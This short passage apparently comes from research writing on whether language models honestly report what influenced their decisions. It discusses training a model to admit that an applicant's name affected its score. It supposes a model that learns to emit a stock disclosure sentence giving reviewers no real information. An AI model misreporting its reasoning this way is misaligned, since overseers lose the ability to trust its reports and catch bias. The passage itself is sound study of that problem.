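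Training a model to report that a name influenced its score is harder than training it to report that it followed a hint. A name may only make a low score somewhat more likely, so the trainers would need many runs to find the files where it affected the score. If they trained the model to mention the name every time, it might learn to produce a stock sentence that gives a reviewer no information about the case.
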